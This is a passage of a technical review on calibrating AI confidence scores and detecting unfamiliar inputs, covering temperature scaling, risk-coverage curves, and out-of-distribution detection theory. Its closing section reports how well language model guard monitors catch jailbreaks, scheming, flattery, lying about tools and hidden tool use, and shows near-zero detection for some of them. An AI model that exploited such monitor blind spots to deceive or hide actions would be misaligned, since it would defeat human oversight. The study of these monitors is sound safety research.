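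The other results fit this account. Bigger networks fit their training data more completely, and weight decay discourages the large weights that produce large logits. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) observed that networks with large weights tended to be less well calibrated. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single fitted number, also removed most of the mismatch, suggesting that the logits were mainly too large. Still, Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", and they left the effect of batch normalisation unexplained.

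More recent evidence supports the idea that overconfidence comes from the gap between training data and new data. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) tested this directly, though in networks that rebuild scenes from images and attach a confidence to each pixel, not in classifiers. When the part of a network that produces confidence was trained to the optimum of its training loss, it was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on unseen frames. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Muon, an algorithm for updating weights, had almost no calibration error on training images but were severely overconfident on test images. The same study found that longer training does not always worsen calibration. With more conventional algorithms, calibration error rose and then fell again, in step with the sharpness of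 the loss (how steeply it climbs when the weights change a little).

Calibration may depend more on when developers stop training than on which network they use. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this to explain why language models straight from their initial training were well calibrated in its tests, while image classifiers only sometimes are. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss starts to rise. The loss matters because miscalibration leaves an easy way to reduce it. If answers with 90% confidence were right only 80% of the time, lowering those scores to 80% would reduce the log-loss. A model whose loss on new data can't be reduced this easily must therefore be nearly calibrated.

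Small classifiers can also be overconfident. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) cites a 2021 proof that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is overconfident even when the data follow exactly the pattern it assumes and there are far more examples than parameters. The overconfidence disappears only as the dataset grows without limit.

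### Newer models, some of them underconfident

By 2021, the trend Guo and colleagues had described, in which newer and more accurate networks were worse calibrated, no longer held. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Among the best calibrated were vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use the sliding filters (convolutions) of a ResNet. Most of the 180 models were still slightly overconfident, and more so under distribution shift. Increasing model size had opposite effects on calibration for familiar and shifted images, which counts against any simple rule that bigger networks are worse calibrated.

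Some training techniques push confidence too low. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct category from 1 to a number such as 0.9 and divides the rest among the other categories. A network that learns these targets perfectly gives 0.9 to answers that are always right, and Minderer and colleagues found that models trained this way were underconfident. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, can have the same effect. In *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025), confidence dropped quickly as the blending got stronger.

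Hekler and colleagues found underconfidence in three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. The researchers suggest that cautious scores may be an advantage in fields such as medicine, but such scores can also trigger false cues. ConvNeXt's accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of about 77%, so a user who is right 80% of the time would be warned against trusting it, even though it is more accurate.

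The same paper tested the networks on altered and newly collected versions of ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs gathered by the original procedure, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Distribution shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every network. The newer models started out underconfident, so their ECE fell because the shift partly cancelled that underconfidence, not because they had become better at judging unfamiliar images.

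It is not known why the newer networks are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list design, pretraining (earlier training on a large general collection of data) and training techniques as possible causes, but did not separate their effects. Pretraining alone probably doesn't explain the underconfidence, since their older vision transformer had also been trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet. They tested only one version of each network, so the comparison between generations is based on six models.

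Foundation models, which learn from large, varied datasets and then serve many tasks, can be underconfident because of how their scores are converted into probabilities. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, classifies a photograph by measuring how similar it is to a description of each category. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting these raw similarities through softmax gives nearly equal probabilities to every category. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 categories the highest possible confidence is about 0.7%. In practice, developers rescale the similarities first, so confidence depends on the scale. This may partly explain why reports on CLIP conflict. Minderer and colleagues judged it well calibrated for its accuracy, whereas the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) reports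 a later finding that it is miscalibrated when used without further training.

### Which claims still hold

The 2017 finding still holds for the kind of network Guo and colleagues studied. Dogah trained ResNets of three sizes from scratch on CIFAR-10 and measured average ECEs of 0.034, 0.036 and 0.043, from smallest to largest network, though the first two differ by less than the variation between training runs. The largest figure is close to the 0.046 that Guo and colleagues reported for their ResNet on the same images.

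Newer networks still have this problem on specialised data. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on four medical image sets, the smallest of which had 780 breast ultrasound images. ResNet and ConvNeXt were better calibrated than the transformers on these sets, the reverse of the order on ImageNet. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with the error rate in every network, including the two newer designs. They conclude that the robustness seen on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found overconfidence in every model family tested on questions about medical images, and neither larger models nor prompts to reason step by step removed it.

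Larger or more accurate networks are not always more overconfident, and newer networks are not always free of the problem. There is better evidence that distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, as it did in every network that Hekler and colleagues tested on altered ImageNet images. For most networks this means more overconfidence, as with the satellite-image models that kept nearly all their cases under heavy cloud, but ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift. A designer cannot tell from a network's age, size or accuracy whether its scores will produce too many warnings or too few, and has to check them against labelled cases from the setting where people will use the network.

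## Can recalibration repair the warning signal?

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidence scores to match its success rates, using held-out data (cases with known answers that were not used in training). It is easy to do and usually corrects scores that are too high or too low. But a cue also has to appear on the right cases, which depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, and recalibration does little to improve that ranking.

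### Temperature scaling

The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. The confidence score becomes

q = max_k exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 2, the cat photograph's logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.74. A user who gets 80% of such photographs right would now see a cue where none appeared before. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. Temperature scaling never changes the answer, because dividing by a positive number leaves the highest logit highest.

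The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log-loss on the held-out cases. Suppose a network with two categories produces logits that differ by 3 on each of 100 held-out cases, so it reports 95% confidence every time, and 80 of its answers are right. The log-loss is lowest when the reported confidence is 80%, which requires a temperature of 2.16, and the average loss falls from 0.65 to 0.50. In practice the logits differ from case to case and the same temperature applies to all of them, so some miscalibration remains.

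Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is a single best temperature if the held-out set contains at least one wrong answer. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as the temperature shrinks towards zero, and the fit pushes every score towards 100%. A system that rarely fails could therefore lose its cues altogether if it is calibrated on a small sample. One remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1, but that would also rule out the correction an underconfident network needs.

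Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on the networks they had found to be overconfident. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10. On the news articles, it reduced the error only from 8.0% to 4.1%.

Platt scaling is an older method for yes-or-no decisions. It takes the logit z for "yes" and fits two numbers, a and b:

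q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

With two categories, temperature scaling is the special case b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. A nonzero b shifts every score towards one of the two answers, which can correct a network that leans towards "yes" but may also change some of its answers.

Isotonic regression sorts the held-out cases by score and fits their outcomes with a step function that never decreases, without assuming a formula. Each new score then takes the height of the step it falls on. More flexible methods need more data. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 held-out images, isotonic regression left the ResNet's ECE at 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling to many categories and fits about ten thousand parameters for 100 categories, raised it to 25.5%.

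### Which cases get the warning

With two categories, the confidence score depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a wider gap gives a higher score at any temperature. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change how cases rank by confidence. A warning threshold of 0.80 on scores scaled with T = 2 flags the same cases as a threshold of about 0.94 on the original scores, so the designer could have moved the threshold instead. Because the ranking is the same, the AUROC does not change, and no threshold separates errors from correct answers better than before.

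Isotonic regression is similar when applied to a single confidence score. It can give neighbouring cases the same score but never reverses their order, so a threshold on the new scores can only pick out groups of cases that a threshold on the original scores could already pick out.

With more than two categories, temperature scaling can change the order. Take a network with 11 categories and two inputs:

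| Input | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and ten 0s | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| B | 4, 2.5 and nine −10s | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Input A has ten weak alternatives to its top category, and input B has one strong alternative. Raising the temperature shifts probability towards weak alternatives, so confidence falls more for A than for B. Above a temperature of about 1.09, confidence is lower for A than for B. If the system warns about the less confident of the two answers, the warning moves from B to A.

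Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* that their calibration methods leave the ranking of cases unchanged. However, they use temperature scaling on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and temperature scaling can change the ranking when there are more than two. The change could help or hurt, since the developer chooses the temperature to lower the log-loss, not to improve the ranking. In the experiments of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, the effect was small. With a temperature fitted on held-out data, the scores separated errors slightly worse than before. Even a temperature fitted on the test answers, which no real system could have, brought a negligible improvement.

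### The risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, the selective risk is the error rate among the cases the model keeps. The risk-coverage curve plots this risk against coverage, the share of cases kept, as the threshold moves. In the earlier example, three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. At 40% coverage the model keeps the two highest-scoring answers, and the risk is zero. At 60% it also keeps the wrong answer at 0.7, and the risk is one in three. At full coverage the risk is two in five. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so any recalibration that preserves the order doesn't change it.

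*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both calibration and ranking in language models that moderate content. Six general-purpose models, all older and much smaller than today's leading ones, decided whether to flag each of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Hu took the probability that a model gave its chosen option as its confidence, and by this measure every model was overconfident. Hu then fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured the ECE on the other half, repeating this over 20 random splits.

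| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

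Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The two columns on the right are the same before and after scaling because the task has two categories.

The largest Qwen model and OLMo started with the same ECE and ended with similar ones, so a buyer comparing moderators on calibration alone would see little difference. But if a person reviewed the half of the items on which each model was less confident, the error rate on the automated half would be 4.4% with Qwen and 24.7% with OLMo. This is partly because OLMo makes more errors to begin with, but its confidence is also worse at identifying them. Compared with the error rate on all items, the rate on the automated half is about two thirds lower for Qwen and less than a quarter lower for OLMo.

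### Training for calibration can make the ranking worse

Recalibration after training at least does the ranking little harm. In tests on image classifiers, Zhu and colleagues found that some methods meant to calibrate scores during training do more. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 90.8% for separating right answers from wrong ones. Mixup reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but also lowered the AUROC to 86.9%. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC to 81.9%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, reduced the ECE to 1.6% and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7%.

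This happens because these methods lower the average confidence mostly by lowering the scores of right answers. The average then matches the accuracy better, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlap more.

On CIFAR-100, however, mixup improved the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for three of four networks. In two of the three, the gain came from making fewer errors, and the confidence ranking got slightly worse.

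*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) later reported the same harm from many methods for out-of-distribution detection, which also make a network underconfident about familiar images it classifies correctly. Hu's results show the same separation between calibration and ranking in language models. A developer who wants cues to appear on the right cases therefore has to measure the ranking directly, because a lower ECE can come with a better, equal or worse ranking.

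### When conditions change after the fit

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training data, the held-out data and the data in use all come from the same distribution. After temperature scaling with T = 2.16, the two-category network reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Suppose the data in use then change, and the network's accuracy falls to 50% but its logits still differ by 3. Its reported confidence stays at 80%, so a user who would be right 75% of the time sees no cue.

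*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) is a large-scale comparison of the leading methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift. Calibration got worse under shift, even where the models kept some of their accuracy. A low ECE on held-out data from the old conditions is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated under new ones.

Recalibration can even remove a safety margin. ConvNeXt was underconfident on the original ImageNet images, which partly protected it on newly collected photographs. Recalibrating it on the original images would mean choosing a temperature below 1, which would raise its scores and probably leave it overconfident on the new photographs. Whether the margin is worth keeping depends on how much harm the needless cues it causes do in ordinary conditions.

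One response is to estimate the shift and recalibrate for it. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) does this without labels from the new conditions, by comparing the model's outputs there with its outputs on familiar data corrupted in known ways. The paper reports good results on types of corruption absent from that corrupted data. But because the estimate relies on the model's own outputs, it would miss a shift that lowers accuracy while leaving the outputs looking normal.

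### When experts disagree about the right answer

Single labels can hide overconfidence where people disagree, and they can also distort recalibration. The usual practice is to collect several judgements per case and keep only the majority label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects temperature scaling, using an artificial dataset of three clusters of points. Two clusters are clear-cut. In the third, 70% of labels are category 1 and 30% are category 2, so the majority label is always category 1. Fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. The ECE measured against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, so a developer who checked only those labels would have believed the recalibration had worked. However, the ECE rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against labels drawn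 from the real mixture.

On real data, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the calibration error but left much of it. Tao and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 people's labels for each image, and ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows. The table gives the ECE measured against individual people's labels.

| Dataset and network | No recalibration | T fitted to majority labels | T fitted to all labels |
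|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 36.0% | 11.6% | 3.5% |

More flexible calibrators fitted to the majority labels did no better on these datasets than a single temperature, so the labels were the problem. The repair is easy if somebody kept the original judgements. A temperature fitted to one randomly chosen person's label per case did as well as one fitted to everyone's labels, because the disagreement shows up across cases. Tao and colleagues also report gains on skin images, but they simulated the dermatologists' labels for that test.

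Dogah also compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of human labels. The single-label temperatures gave worse Brier scores in all nine combinations of network and dataset. The Brier score here is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the shares of people choosing each category, and the average gap was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. Isotonic regression gave the same pattern. Distribution shift may have contributed to the language gap, because Dogah fitted the single-label temperatures on ordinary validation items and tested them on ChaosNLI, which collects unusually ambiguous ones. Tao and colleagues avoided this shift by splitting ChaosNLI into halves for fitting and testing.

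How a cue should handle such cases depends on why people disagree. If two readers dispute how a sentence should be understood, there may be no further fact to settle it, and a score that reflects the split gives the user accurate information. If two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle the matter, so the cue should reflect the chance that the AI's answer agrees with the biopsy. Neither the majority label nor the spread of opinions measures that chance.

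### Where recalibration does help

Recalibration can repair scores that rank answers well but are on the wrong scale, like those of the AI that gave every right answer 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5. Isotonic regression fitted to its past answers would turn 0.6 into 1 and 0.5 into 0, and cues would then appear on all the wrong answers and no others.

Recalibration has an advantage over searching the same record for a threshold because a single fit serves every user. One person can use a threshold of 75% and another 90% without a new search. Hu likewise recommends temperature scaling to make probability thresholds interpretable, and relies on the ranking to choose which items to review.

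Calibrated scores can also be used to estimate how many errors to expect, unlike the CIFAR-10 ResNet's original scores. An ECE of 0.8% means average confidence is within 0.8 points of accuracy. The network made 6.2 errors per hundred images, so the estimate from its recalibrated scores is between 5.4 and 7.0. That is accurate enough to plan how many people should check the output, as long as conditions stay the same.

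Recalibration also makes the scores of different models comparable. Hao and colleagues used this to divide questions between a small language model and a large, expensive one. They calibrated both on held-out questions, sorted the questions into groups by the small model's confidence, and measured how much more confident the large model was in each group. The small model answers first, and its answer stands if its confidence falls in a group where the large model was only slightly more confident. Otherwise, the question goes to the large model. When the small model handled the same share of questions, calibrated scores gave better accuracy than uncalibrated ones on all five language benchmarks. On ImageNet they made little difference, because the small model was already well calibrated.

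The routing became less useful when Hao and colleagues corrupted the images. They scored it by how much of the accuracy gap between the two models it recovered, averaged over all ways of dividing the work. Random division would score 0.5. The routing scored 0.80 on the original ImageNet images, but under the heaviest corruption it scored 0.64 with noise, 0.60 with motion blur and 0.54 with fog.

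## Can detecting unfamiliar inputs tell the system when to warn?

Recalibrated scores match success rates only while conditions stay the same, so a system also needs a way to detect when conditions have changed. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the model's training data, could do this. It works best on inputs that are very different from the training data. It predicts errors in general less well, because models get many unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

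### Four kinds of detector

A detector gives each input a score that should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, and flags every input that scores below a threshold. The simplest score is the network's confidence, measured as its maximum softmax probability, which relies on the network being less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

The energy score uses the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities:

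E = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy score reflects both the overall size of the logits and the differences between them, while a confidence score reflects only the differences. The cat photograph with logits of 5, 2 and 1 has a confidence of 0.94 and an energy score of 5.07. An input with logits of 1, −2 and −3 has the same confidence but an energy score of only 1.07, so a detector could flag it for showing little evidence of any category.

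Feature-based detectors look one step earlier, at the activations in the layer before the logits. The most common one uses the Mahalanobis distance. The designer calculates the average features of each training category, μ_c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. For an input with features e(x), the score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

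The score is an input's squared distance to the nearest category average, scaled by the normal variation and negated so that familiar inputs score higher. Suppose one feature has a variance of 4 and another, unrelated feature has a variance of 0.25. An input 2 units from the average scores −1 if the difference is along the first feature, but −16 if it is along the second, which rarely varies that much.

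Density models estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, without using category labels, and flag improbable inputs. For text, the usual score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the input's words.

Researchers usually test detectors on familiar test images mixed with images from another dataset. AUROC measures how well the scores separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so it does not depend on whether the model's answers are right. Another common measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For scores based on logits, the average FPR@95 was over 60%, so a system that warned only about flagged inputs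 would have missed most unfamiliar ones.

### Why confidence rises far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence usually rises as inputs get stranger in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is a very common component that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

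Take a network with a single input x and two categories, whose logits are 2x and x. Its confidence in the first category is

exp(2x) / (exp(2x) + exp(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The network's confidence is 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 10. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the network would assign far higher confidence to an input at x = 10 than to anything in its training data.

Larger ReLU networks behave the same way because they are piecewise linear. They divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading categories have exactly the same rate, the gap between the top logit and the rest keeps widening,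 and confidence approaches 1. The proof covers almost every direction and assumes that no region has two categories with identical linear terms, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With T = 2, the confidence at x = 10 falls to 0.993, but it reaches 0.99995 again at x = 20. The energy score helps only in the negative direction. At x = −10, the logits are −20 and −10, so the network is again 99.995% confident, but in the second category. The energy score there is about −10, which is low enough to flag. At x = 10, the score is about 20, far higher than anywhere in the training data, so the detector would treat the input as especially familiar.

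The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the proof doesn't apply directly to images, although Hein and colleagues note that the same mechanism can still produce high confidence there. The proof also doesn't cover radial basis function networks, which calculate their logits from how close an input is to stored training examples. When an input is far from all of those examples, every logit is near zero, so all categories get about the same probability.

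Hein and colleagues propose adding noise images to the training data of ReLU networks and training the networks to have low confidence on these images and on the nearby variations that raise confidence most. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image sets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would sometimes warn the user at the wrong moment, because the AI can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that correctly classified 93.7% of the small images in CIFAR-10 and 80.4% of brightened copies. The table applies these rates to 1,000 images of each kind, with a perfect detector that flags all the brightened images and none of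 the originals.

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (original) | 937: no cue needed | 63: silent failures |
| Unfamiliar (brightened) | 804: false cues | 196: correct cues |

The detector catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but only about 20% of its cues are on images the network got wrong. A user who is right 80% of the time and redoes all 1,000 flagged images gets 800 right, four fewer than the network.

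Under the strongest brightening, the network was right only 37.9% of the time. If the user could still recognise 80% of the images, redoing the flagged ones would now add 421 correct answers. Unfamiliarity therefore justifies a cue only when it has made the AI less reliable than the user, and the detector's score does not measure how far the AI's reliability has fallen.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images on 27 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, using two networks for each pair. Some of the unfamiliar images showed new categories. Others were blurred, brightened or pixelated, or contained adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to fool a network. In most cases, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more errors on altered images than on new categories, and it also rejected many correct answers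 on the altered images.

When the unfamiliar inputs all belong to new categories, a perfect detector misses only the network's errors on familiar inputs. These make up a larger share of all errors as unfamiliar inputs become rarer. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 inputs belong to new categories, which a classifier must get wrong, and the classifier also gets 6% of the other 900 wrong. A perfect detector then catches 100 errors and misses 54. If only 10 of every 1,000 inputs belong to new categories, it catches 10 errors and misses about 59.

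### Testing the wrong task

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticise researchers who say their detectors prevent a classifier's failures but test them on a surrogate task, detecting images from another dataset. Such a test rewards a detector for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. It also depends on a subjective choice of what counts as unfamiliar. For example, if a classifier has learned to tell apes from bears, it isn't obvious whether an ape of a breed missing from the training data should count as unfamiliar.

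Jaeger and colleagues instead compared methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, an average error rate, so lower is better. The table compares plain softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance, both used with a vision transformer.

| Trained on | Tested with | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | New subtypes of known categories | 7.0% | 15.8% |
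| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | New categories (Tiny ImageNet) | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| House numbers | New categories (CIFAR-10) | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Confidence did better on ordinary, corrupted and subtype images, where the classifier could still be right. The Mahalanobis distance did slightly better in the two tests with new categories, which leave out the classifier's ordinary errors on familiar images. But it did worse than confidence for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and shown house numbers (47.0% against 45.6%, where lower is better). No method from the literature beat the plain confidence score across the whole range of tests.

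Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make confidence scores look worse at detecting errors than they are. Software usually stores numbers with 32 bits, which rounds many very high scores to exactly 1 and erases the ranking among them. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was about 95% with 64-bit numbers and 86% with 32-bit numbers.

### Why detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

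Real detectors also fail at the surrogate task of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues argue that this is because scores taken from a classifier measure something other than unfamiliarity. A network trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an airplane, and an airplane may share some of the features that separate cats from dogs.

In one demonstration, a network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Where the features do differ, the designer still has to know which ones matter. For networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the features that best revealed one unfamiliar dataset did worse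 on others, so a designer would need to know which inputs to expect to choose the right ones.

Scores based on confidence have a different weakness. They measure how unsure the network is about which category to choose, and familiar images can be ambiguous. The network is less confident about ImageNet photographs that fit several labels than about other familiar images, and the scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network's uncertainty about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures was also indistinguishable from its uncertainty about familiar images.

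Li and colleagues found the same problem in a language model that judged how one sentence relates to another. At a threshold that 95% of familiar examples passed, more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, also passed. The detector did poorly, but SNLI poses the same kind of question, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly. Without the model's accuracy on SNLI, it is unclear how many silent failures this would have caused.

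Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies, larger models and more training data, and found that these add distinguishing features only slowly. To estimate the best result any feature-based detector could achieve, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the largest model, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set of unfamiliar images. That ceiling would still be high enough for many uses, but the best existing detector scored well below it, which is the larger practical problem.

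Another remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of the new-category tests, though not on handwritten digits. But it also lowered the network's accuracy on its original task, and by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Adding an "anything else" category to the classifier worked only when the unfamiliar images resembled those used to train that category. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice.

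Ensembles combine several networks and use disagreement among them as a warning. They become less useful as training data accumulate because the networks increasingly agree, even if unfamiliar inputs don't become rarer.

Density models do not rely on categories, but Li and colleagues show that a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same probability, even though −2 almost certainly comes from the familiar data, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would rank larger numbers as less probable and have an AUROC of about 0.92, the best possible. The best detector compares how probable an input is under the unfamiliar and familiar distributions, but the training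 data contain no information about the unfamiliar one.

### What theory allows

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied whether any training method could guarantee good detection. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the lowest achievable error rate as it gets more of them. The same algorithm must do this for every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They proved that no algorithm can do so for all possible pairings.

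One reason detection can fail is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and unfamiliar ones evenly between 1 and 3. An input between 1 and 2 could be either. The best rule accepts this middle range if most inputs in use are familiar and flags it if most are unfamiliar. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so the system can't learn from them which rule to choose.

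Learnability requires that the lowest achievable error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs equal the weighted average of the lowest errors on each. That average is zero here, because accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and flagging everything makes none on unfamiliar ones. But no rule has an error rate below 25% on an even mixture, so the requirement isn't met.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is unlearnable if the detector comes from a family of models of limited complexity (finite VC dimension) that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that the guarantee probably means little in practice. An extended version, *On the Learnability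 of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing a threshold.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some settings, including some where unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that designers need different algorithms for different situations.

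Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider earlier theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks. They prove that detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some distance τ from familiar ones. The detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the familiar data. If the familiar data can spread without limit, though, no fixed number of examples is enough for every case. The designer also has to know τ, which can't be determined from familiar examples alone.

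### Adding detectors to language model monitors

Developers increasingly use guard models, classifiers that read a chatbot's conversations and flag unsafe ones. They can miss kinds of failure that were absent from their training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether out-of-distribution detectors could catch these failures. Existing guard models have seen so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find unfamiliar ones, so the researchers trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set.

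They added the detector's score to the guard model's, giving it as much weight as possible without missing more familiar unsafe conversations. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations were flagged. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with each of two detectors, one using perplexity and the other Mahalanobis distance.

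| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed software tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
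| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

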